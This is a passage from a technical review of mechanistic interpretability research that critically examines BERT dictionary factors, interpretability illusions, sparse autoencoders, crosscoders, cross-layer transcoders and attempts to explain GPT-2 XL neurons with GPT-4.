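Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of actual verbs that the method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The lead of 0.2 points over the fine-tuned BERT is too small to mean much, and the comparison is uneven because the other two tools tag every word while the classifier only sorts uses of one word. The result matters even without a lead, because a direction learned without any labels separates verbs from other uses on a corpus that people annotated independently.

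The test does not confirm the more specific label that Yun and colleagues gave the factor, "leaving, exiting". Their top examples at layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son in his will, a story left unfinished, and a government that left thousands unemployed. "Left" is a verb in all three, but it never means "exited". The factor seems to track the part of speech more closely than the meaning.

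Other word factors fit their labels less well. The label for factor 33 is "light" as a noun, meaning what makes things visible, but its top examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and a light-industrial building. In the first version of the paper, Yun and colleagues wrote that all the top words for such factors had a single sense. They later revised this to "nearly all" and called the factor for "light" a rare exception. The top examples of the factor for "park" as a personal name also include text about the band Linkin Park, a football ground and the guests of a theme park.

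### Patterns in phrases

For factors that peak later, the researchers described a pattern and counted how many of the top 200 examples at each layer matched it. These are five of the ten factors they list as typical:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a measurement converted in brackets ("unit exchange") | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| an institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
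| consecutive years, as in football seasons | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a place in the US, as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |

A typical match for the first pattern is "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". The top examples at layers 4 and 6 contain brackets and often numbers, as in references to a journal's volume and issue, but none is a unit conversion. Yun and colleagues therefore describe the factor as developing gradually from these components. The percentages are also compatible with another possibility, that BERT uses roughly the same direction for bracketed text in the middle layers and for conversions in the later ones.

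The scores also depend on the wording of the label. The example texts that accompany each label come from layer 8, and a label that suits one layer may suit another less well, even if the factor is equally clear at both. The scores measure how many of the strongest examples are conversions, not how many conversions activate the factor, so a factor that responded to one conversion in ten could still score 95.5%.

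### Edited sentences

Besides examining the top examples for factor 35, which they label "consecutive adjectives", Yun and colleagues edited a sentence and measured the factor's coefficient at layer 8. The sentence came from a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

| Sentence | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| original | 9.5 |
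| other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| a new sentence that praises a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| three adjectives replaced by an "unknown" token | 5.3 |
| an unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun et al. take this as confirming that the coefficient rises as a text comes closer to the pattern. The table does show that the factor generalises to new wording, but the factor fits its label imperfectly. The sentence with neutral adjectives keeps the full list and scores 6.2, while the one that has lost three adjectives ("thrilling and sometimes downright silly songs") scores 7.8. If the factor responded to lists of adjectives, the sentence with the full list should score higher. "Words of judgement in a review" may be a better description, and it also fits the top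 examples, which mostly come from reviews of films, records and television. The unrelated sentence doesn't help to choose between the two labels because it contains neither a list of adjectives nor a review. A list of plain adjectives from a geography text would have been a better control.

### Repetition and biographies

The highest-level factors respond to longer passages, so it is hard to see which parts of a passage activate them. Yun and colleagues used LIME, a method that explains a single output of a complicated function by fitting a simple function around it. They made many copies of a passage with random tokens replaced by the "unknown" token, measured the factor's coefficient for each copy, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the coefficient from which tokens remain. A token with a large positive weight helps activate the factor.

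At layer 10, factor 297 responds to repetition. One of its top passages contains the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, and another lists classes of airline passenger three times in almost the same words. The repeated text varies so much that the factor seems to detect repetition regardless of what is repeated. Factor 322 responds to the openings of biographies, where LIME gave high weights to names, dates of birth, relatives and careers. LIME shows which parts of the input affect the factor, but not whether the factor affects BERT's output.

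### Convincing examples from random directions

Most of the evidence for the factors consists of top examples, and a study of the same model shows that these can easily mislead. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT base about 625,000 sentences from four collections and took one vector per sentence from the last layer. Annotators then read sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen them, and recorded whether the sentences in each set had something in common.

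| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| highest values on one coordinate | 80% of 25 sets |
| highest values along a random direction | 82% of 33 sets |
| chosen at random | 14% of 29 sets |

By this test, an arbitrary direction looks as meaningful as a coordinate of the model. The patterns also differed between collections of text. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

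Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are often alike. Each collection occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. The annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.5 patterns per direction to more than 1.5.

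Both results suggest that a coordinate has no stable meaning of its own, though they appear to contradict each other. Yun and colleagues found no clear meaning in single coordinates, but they studied word vectors and looked for a meaning, while Bolukbasi and colleagues studied sentence vectors and accepted any shared property, including equal length.

The illusion does not affect all the factors equally. The "left" factor did well on a second collection of texts, with labels that the researchers had not written, and over its whole range of coefficients instead of only the highest. A random direction is unlikely to pass such a test. The evidence for factors like "something unfortunate happened" is only the top 200 examples and a broad description, which random directions can also produce. Yun and colleagues built a website where readers can look up other factors, to reduce what they call "cherry-picking"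 bias, but this doesn't help if the top examples make every factor look more meaningful than it is.

A comparison with other directions would help more. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports such a comparison for Pythia-70M. A language model scored how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, and directions from dictionary learning scored higher than all the baselines tested.

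More recent results are less encouraging. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the random one it started from. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a similar test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The constraint still leaves substantial room for learning, because a vector of length one with a component of 0.8 along the random direction can have a component of 0.6 along a learned one (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In 2,304 dimensions, a purely random direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The high score therefore shows that a large random component barely affects the test result, not that random directions are nearly as good as learned ones.

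A close approximation of the vectors would not prove that the factors are right either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common.

Yun and colleagues also did not ablate any factor, so BERT may contain the "left" direction without using it. Bricken and colleagues later did ablate their Arabic feature.

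### What a smooth curve shows

The importance scores are meant to show how features develop over the layers, but when a feature peaks early and then fades, the skip connections alone could explain the curve. BERT normalises the vector after each block has added its output, which shrinks whatever was there before. Suppose a block adds a vector at right angles to the existing one and half as long. The sum is √1.25 ≈ 1.12 times as long as the existing vector, and normalisation restores the old length, so an earlier feature loses about 11% of its strength. After twelve such blocks, or six layers, the feature has declined smoothly to 26% of its original strength, even though none of the blocks has anything to do with it.

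Measurements of BERT support the idea that vectors mostly pass through. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of each attention block into a part that comes from the token's own vector and a part that comes from all other tokens. They compared the lengths of the two parts:

mixing ratio = length from other tokens / (length from other tokens + length from the token itself)

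The ratio would be 97% if calculated from the attention weights alone. It averages 18.8% when the skip connection and normalisation are included, so the token's own part is roughly four times as long as the rest. Kobayashi and colleagues did not analyse the MLP blocks, which also add to the vector.

A rising curve needs another explanation, since passing a vector on does not strengthen a feature. But the importance score picks its 1,000 largest coefficients separately at each layer, so the curve may compare different words. In a made-up case with two texts, where the score is just the largest coefficient, this can happen:

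| | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| issue number in a journal reference | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| conversion from inches to centimetres | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| importance score | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The score for "unit exchange" rises steadily, but its top examples change between layers 6 and 8, and they don't show unit conversion before layer 8. The curve is therefore poor evidence that BERT builds the feature step by step.

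The experiment with "left" is better because it compares the same word at every layer. The gap between verbs and other uses grows from layer 0 to layer 2 and again from layer 2 to layer 4, and skip connections alone would not widen it. This suggests that at least two stages contribute. The evidence is still indirect, because a factor's coefficient also depends on which other factors are available to explain the vector. A direct test would measure how much the output of each attention and MLP block adds along the "left" direction, then ablate those blocks one at a time and together. The distinction between blocks matters because, according to *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), autoencoders trained at the same layer capture different features depending on whether they receive the attention output, the MLP output or the residual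 stream.

Averaging over many tokens can make a feature seem to persist across layers when it doesn't. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the vectors from all layers of a model, mostly using the Pythia family. Like Yun and colleagues, they treated each layer's vector as a separate example. Over ten million tokens, most features were active at many layers, but for a single token, a feature was often active at only one. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

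They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a feature is active. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance is zero for each token but 9 for the two together. In the trained autoencoders, a feature's variance for a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens. A feature's average activation can therefore change smoothly across layers even if the feature is active at only a few layers for each token.

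Nobody has shown that the same holds for BERT's factors, and the method may contribute to the effect. The autoencoder allowed only 32 active features per vector, so a small change between layers could replace one feature with a similar one. Lawson and colleagues think the directions drift from layer to layer. They tried to correct for this by translating each layer's vectors into the last layer's terms, but the result changed little. If directions drift, a dictionary with one fixed direction per feature will split a persistent feature into several. Crosscoders avoid this by giving each feature a separate direction at every layer.

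## Features that extend over layers: crosscoders and what they measure

A feature can appear at many layers because it persists in the residual stream. Later layers can also move the same information onto a new direction, or several layers can each compute part of the feature.

A fourth case is amplification, in which a later layer strengthens what an earlier one wrote. These cases are hard to tell apart by looking at the residual stream. Suppose a feature is present in the text, and only layers 5 and 6 write along two coordinates.

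| Case | Layer 5 adds | Layer 6 adds | Stream after layer 6 | Stream if layer 5 adds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| persistence | (1, 0) | nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| amplification | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| drift | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| joint construction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Under amplification and drift, layer 6 responds to what layer 5 wrote, so it adds nothing if layer 5's contribution is removed. Under joint construction, layer 6 computes its contribution from information that was in the stream before layer 5. If both layers wrote along the same direction, joint construction would produce the same stream as amplification, and only the last column would distinguish them.

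### Why two layers might share one feature

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, gives a theoretical reason to expect layers to build features jointly. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so one can redraw two consecutive layers as "almost parallel branches" with an extra link from the earlier to the later. If a computation doesn't use that link, the two layers act like a single wider layer. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can therefore split one step across two layers.

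Suppose layer 5 has a neuron that is active for dice and poetry, and layer 6 has one that is active for dice and knives. Neither uses the other's output.

| Text about | Neuron in layer 5 | Neuron in layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dice | 1 | 1 |
| poetry | 1 | 0 |
| knives | 0 | 1 |

If the neurons write along separate axes, a later layer can recover dice as ReLU(n₅ + n₆ − 1), poetry as ReLU(n₅ − n₆) and knives as ReLU(n₆ − n₅). This is the two-neuron code for animals with its neurons in different layers, and it has the same weakness, since poetry and knives together look like dice. Because three features share two neurons, this is a case of what Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Layers could also share a feature when neurons are plentiful, as attention heads can. A dictionary trained on both layers' outputs together could separate dice from poetry, which a dictionary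 trained only on n₅'s output could never do.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a dictionary of this kind. At each token position, it takes the vectors x₁, x₂, … from all the chosen layers and computes one shared list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

It then uses that list to approximate every layer's vector:

x_l ≈ D_l f + b_l

Each layer has its own encoder matrix E_l and decoder matrix D_l. Column i of D_l is the direction of feature i at layer l, which can be written d_il. Training minimises

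Σ_l (squared error at layer l) + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i1‖ + ‖d_i2‖ + …)

A crosscoder identifies a feature across layers by the tokens on which the feature is active, whereas Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT identifies it by its direction.

The brackets in the penalty add up the lengths of the feature's directions. An alternative is to join the directions into one long vector and penalise its length, which is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The choice affects how strongly the penalty discourages spreading a feature over layers. For a feature with a length of 1 at each of 18 layers, the first version gives 18, the same total as 18 separate features in separate autoencoders, while the second gives √18, or about 4.2. Lindsey and colleagues used the first version, so their penalty was no smaller for a feature that extended over many layers than for separate features at each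 layer.

How the lengths are combined can change what a crosscoder seems to find. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to find features that only one of them has. Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up report in which computing the two lengths separately and adding them encouraged such features, while computing one joint length produced none.

### How features spread over 18 layers

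A shared dictionary is useful even if the only thing features do across layers is persist. Lindsey and colleagues imagine two features that are present at five successive layers and combine to form a third, which is present at the last three of those layers. Separate autoencoders, one for each layer, would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while a good crosscoder would need three.

In one experiment, a crosscoder was trained on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared with 18 separate autoencoders, one for each layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, although at large compute budgets it needed about twice the training compute to reach a given loss. It also described the activations with far fewer active features, counted across the whole model. This suggests that layers repeat much of the same information,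 but that could be simply because features persist in the residual stream from one layer to the next.

To see where features are strong, the researchers plotted the lengths of the decoder directions at each layer for 50 random features. For most features, the length peaked at one layer and fell on both sides of it. The decline was sudden for some features but often gradual, and many kept a substantial length at most or even all layers. The researchers also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, and no window size stood out as a natural extent for features.

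The features' directions were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that skip connections are not simply passing these features along.

A separate experiment suggests where the drift comes from. The researchers trained a crosscoder to read the stream just before an MLP block and to reconstruct both that vector and the block's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the block, those present in both places, and those newly computed by the block. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words like these. For features present in both places, the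 direction in the stream and the direction in the block's output were only weakly similar on average. An MLP block may therefore write many existing features back to the stream in a different direction without changing their content, which would rotate their overall direction in the stream.

If a feature grows gradually over several layers, those layers could be building it together. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next could amplify it. They think that determining which happens would require tracing the circuits involved.

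### One feature in place of a chain of copies

Tracing circuits was the purpose of the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude Haiku 3.5. Each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP block there and at every later layer. If a₁, a₂, … are the lists of feature strengths at successive layers, the predicted output of the block at layer l is

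D₁→l a₁ + D₂→l a₂ + … + D_l→l a_l

The researchers then replaced all the MLP blocks with these predictions and tested the resulting model on prompts that the original 18-layer model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. With ten million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

A graph drawn for a single prompt shows how the active features affected one another and the output. The paths from input to output averaged 3.7 steps when each layer had its own transcoder, and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with Copenhagen features at layer 1, which write directly to all the later layers.

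Shorter paths also leave fewer places where the explanation can stop before reaching the input. The cross-layer transcoder traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, compared with 37% for the separate transcoders. The remaining influence came from errors in the transcoders' predictions.

However, the original model may contain this chain, with each layer amplifying what the previous one wrote. If so, suppressing the Copenhagen feature at layer 4 should weaken what later layers add. In the replacement model, the layer-1 feature supplies those additions directly, so they would stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. The researchers say the graph misrepresents the mechanism if the loop exists in the original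 model.

The perturbation experiments compared the effects of changing the activations in the replacement model and the original. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

A cross-layer transcoder can also skip steps that compute something new, rather than just copy earlier results. Suppose layer 1 computes whether inputs a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and layer 2 computes whether both pairs differ. If each input is either on or off, both pairs differ in only four of the 16 possible combinations. Four features at layer 1, each recognising one of these combinations, can supply layer 2's output directly. The transcoder's predictions are then perfect, but its explanation omits the computation in layer 2.

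Ameisen and colleagues' penalty increases only slightly for such shortcuts. The penalty for each feature is tanh(c × length × activation), where c is a constant and length is that of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder directions. If c and the activation are both 1, a feature that writes to one layer with length 1 has a penalty of tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Writing to a second layer with the same length raises this to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89, whereas using a second feature would raise the total to 1.52.

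*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew, and finds that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage it. In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Decoder lengths should be interpreted with the same caution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures the share of each feature's decoder length that goes to layers after the one it reads, using cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The share is generally above 0.8 for features that do not align with a neuron, and about 0.5 for a group of late-layer features that do. A neuron writes only to the output of its own block, so even in that group, about half of the decoder length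 describes the outputs of later blocks, which may be responding to the neuron or computing something related in parallel.

### Eight layers written, two layers read

Decoder lengths show in which layers a feature helps to reconstruct activations. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) asked which layers determine whether a crosscoder feature is active. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and compared two measures.

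The first, norm coherence, uses the lengths of a feature's decoder directions:

(‖d_i1‖ + ‖d_i2‖ + … + ‖d_i8‖) / (the largest of the eight)

It is 8 if all the lengths are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. The second, functional coherence, has the same form but replaces each length with a dependence s_l:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) / (the largest of the eight)

To measure s_l, the researchers set layer l's input to the crosscoder to zero, left the other seven unchanged, and calculated the average relative change in the feature's activation. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, another by 40%, and each of the other six by 5%, the functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3)/0.8 ≈ 1.9.

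In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. So a typical feature wrote almost evenly to eight layers but took its activation mainly from about two layers. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers.

That conclusion depends on what we expect of a crosscoder. Suppose a feature persists with strength 1 at all eight layers. One encoder reads it from the third layer alone, and another reads an eighth of it from each layer. Both give an activation of 1 and reconstruct all eight layers equally well, but the first has a functional coherence of 1 and the second has 8. So a feature can be present at every layer and still have a low functional coherence. Lindsey and colleagues also trained crosscoders whose features read from only one layer by design, as the features of a cross-layer transcoder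 do. All of those features would score 1, however many layers they extend over.

The test also cannot show which layers computed the feature, because it changes only the crosscoder's input, after the language model has computed all its activations. Finding out which layers computed it would require ablating the layers themselves, as in the last column of the first table.

### Shared weights and masked layers

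Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. In a standard crosscoder, the weights for different layers are independent, so nothing in the design connects a feature's direction at one layer with its direction at the next. The new version builds all of them from shared parts. In its simplest form, the weight that connects coordinate j of layer l with feature i is

W_j1 U_i1 V_l1 + W_j2 U_i2 V_l2 + …

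Each term combines a direction (the W values) with a pattern over layers (the V values), and all features share these directions and patterns. The U values set each term's weight in feature i. The main experiments use a more flexible factorisation, a tensor ring, in which a pattern's effect can vary with the feature.

The second change is random masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros at each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight original vectors. At least one of the eight inputs is masked at about a third of tokens.

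| Model | Error, standard crosscoder | Error, shared weights and masking | F1, separate autoencoders | F1, standard crosscoder | F1, shared weights | F1, shared weights and masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.64 | 0.33 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.05 | 0.03 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
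| Gemma 2 2B | 3.29 | 2.07 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The F1 score measures how well the best single feature separates classes of text, such as languages or professions, averaged over six tasks. The new version scored higher than the standard crosscoder on all four models, with or without masking. It did not always beat separate autoencoders at reconstruction, for example on Gemma, where their error was 1.58.

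With both changes, functional coherence roughly doubled. Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each feature's strongest tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. The number of features with a shared meaning rose from 160 to 2,045 on GPT-2 Small and from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma. The number with only a surface pattern also rose on three of the four models.

In the new dictionary for Gemma, a feature for verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "campaigned", "pleaded") had a functional coherence of 7.1, and one for US states and cities had 6.9. A digit detector and a closing-bracket detector scored 1.0, although their norm coherence was above 5. This association is suggestive, but a score of 1.0 doesn't mean that information about digits exists at only one layer. A token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, and the digit detector may read it at the layer where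 that is easiest.

### Does masking find distributed features or create them?

Masking directly favours dictionaries that read from many layers. In the earlier example of a feature with strength 1 at all eight layers, the encoder that reads only the third layer loses the feature completely 5% of the time, so its average squared error is 0.05. The encoder that takes an eighth of its reading from each layer loses only an eighth of the feature's strength for each masked layer, and its average squared error is about 0.008. Training therefore favours the second encoder, even though the language model's activations are the same in both cases.

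The measurements fit this explanation. On Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to about 4, while reconstruction error rose by only about 5%. So a dictionary that reads from four layers fits the activations almost as well as one that reads from two. F1 fell by up to 14 points over the same range and was always best without masking. The better probing results therefore come from the shared weights, which did not raise functional coherence on their own. The judge's ratings don't separate the effects of masking and weight sharing, because Demou and colleagues compared the standard crosscoder only with the version that had both.

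*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives another example of how different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well. In standard crosscoders for a small model trained on children's stories, the feature with the largest effect on an MLP neuron supplied on average 30% of the total effect from all features. A penalty on the other features' contributions doubled this share with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Someone who compared the two dictionaries without knowing about the penalty could easily mistake the difference for a fact about the model.

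Even with masking, an encoder gains nothing by reading from layers that contain no usable information about a feature. Masking a standard crosscoder also failed to raise functional coherence, so rewarding the encoder for spreading its reading over layers was not enough on its own. Demou and colleagues attribute this to the standard crosscoder's independent weights, which offer no mechanism for extending a feature to new layers, whereas shared weights change together.

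A score of 7.1 is therefore some evidence that information about advocacy verbs is available at most of the eight layers. Replacing each layer's input with its average instead of zero would have given better evidence. A layer can add the same constant to a feature's activation for every token, and setting that layer to zero removes the constant, even though the constant carries no information about the feature.

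Masking most plausibly finds features that are available at many layers and creates a dictionary that reads them from more of those layers. Such features may persist across layers without several layers having built them. Demou and colleagues also trained each version only once and studied only eight middle layers.

### How many features could layers hold together?

Cross-layer superposition has a clear theoretical motivation, and Shi and colleagues note that, in toy settings, parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms that are spread over layers. They consider it unresolved whether crosscoder features in trained language models reflect a representation shared across layers or one feature appearing repeatedly. They also found no standalone audit of whether cross-layer transcoders are faithful, like those done for sparse autoencoders.

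No published limit was found on how many features several layers can hold together. The existing limits apply to a single vector with m dimensions. The widths of the layers can't simply be added to get m, because consecutive vectors in the residual stream are far from independent. For example, if two layers have 100 dimensions each and the second only copies the first layer's vector, the two vectors contain 200 numbers but no more information than the first 100.

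Shi and colleagues also want any limit to distinguish joint access to several layers from access to the state that the network passes on. A crosscoder receives the vectors from all its layers at once, while layer 10 of the transformer receives only the stream as it stands after layer 9. If layer 6 had overwritten something that layer 3 wrote, a crosscoder could still recover it from the earlier vector, but layer 10 could not. Shi and colleagues add that if most features that extend over layers turn out to be produced once and then amplified, the existing limits for single layers may already describe the relevant bottlenecks.

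## Explaining a network one neuron at a time: what the attempts found

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders all replace a network's neurons with units that a second network learns. A more direct approach is to keep the neurons and try to describe what each one does. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons, far too many for people to examine by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to describe them.

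### Explain, simulate, score

Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short description, such as "words related to dice".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if the description is no help.

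OpenAI released the descriptions and scores for every neuron and called the descriptions imperfect. The vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that the description captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for k unrelated things that are all rare and equally frequent. A description that covers only one of them would get a correlation score of about 1/√k and capture about 1/k of the variance.

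| Things that activate the neuron | Things the description covers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dice and poetry | both | 1 |
| dice and poetry | dice | 0.71 |
| four unrelated things | one | 0.50 |
| ten unrelated things | one | 0.32 |

A description that covers only one of a neuron's two meanings captures half the variance, so a neuron near the 50% threshold could have a second meaning that its description leaves out. A description that lists both meanings, such as "dice or poetry", would score 1 even though the neuron is polysemantic. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a description that fits ten times as many tokens as the neuron responds to scores 0.32 even if the neuron has a single narrow meaning. Leo Gao, who worked on the project, noticed that the descriptions were too broad.

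Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its descriptions, and that more capable models wrote better descriptions. People's descriptions still scored higher than GPT-4's.

Scores also rose when the explained model had a different activation function, the nonlinearity that acts on each neuron. Anthropic had earlier tried one called SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. According to *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit*, a summary on LessWrong, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with SoLU. But SoLU may also have made other features even harder to find.

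Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. EleutherAI estimated that using Llama 3.1 to describe 1.5 million dictionary features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Do the descriptions hold up?

A correlation can be high even if a description fails on many individual texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions. The first required the neuron to be active on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The second required the concept to affect the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

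Distributed coding would explain both failures. A neuron that helps encode several concepts will also be active on texts about the concepts its description leaves out, and changing the neuron may have little effect if many neurons encode the described concept together. But both failures would also occur if the neuron encoded a single concept and the description was wrong.

The choice of texts also matters. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the apparent meaning of a BERT coordinate changed when they switched to another collection of texts. Their result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than people sometimes assume, because it concerns coordinates of a layer's output vectors, where there is less reason to expect features to line up with the axes. But the neuron whose strongest examples were nearly all "Schönhe" was an MLP neuron, and its examples would have misled GPT-4 as easily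 as a person.

### A second look at GPT-2 XL

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the 2023 project, now thinks most neurons are readable. On 15 October 2026, by then at the startup Goodfire, he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

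For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In extracts from his essay quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata bases his argument on neurons that look polysemantic until someone finds what their inputs have in common. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both are V-shaped. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. In a large language model, he found a neuron that was active on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the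 addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

In other cases, a neuron comes to respond to more things during training. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters are no longer adjacent. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the remaining polysemanticity, with no need for superposition.

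The jump from 1.7% to 70% is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which a description by GPT-4 predicted more than half of the variance, while the 70% is the share that a researcher judges to have one main meaning. thezvi warns against comparing the old figure with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, which also comes from a different model.

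Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. People can disagree about whether the "do it yourself" neuron has a single meaning because its history connects the meanings, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would have trouble predicting one from the other.

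Counting by poles also makes the figures harder to use as evidence against superposition. If a neuron's positive activations represent dice and its negative activations represent poetry, each pole has a clear meaning, but the neuron stores two features in one dimension, like the opposite pairs in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If every pole in a layer had its own meaning, the layer would have twice as many features as neurons.

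A description of a neuron's main function also mostly covers its strong activations. The Hebrew feature did not appear among any neuron's strongest examples, so it could exist in a network whose neurons all looked easy to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B by testing how easily a judge can tell which examples belong to the same unit. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range of activations. Cammarata may therefore be right about what most neurons mainly do, even if many features share the neurons' weaker activity.

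### Circuits made of neurons

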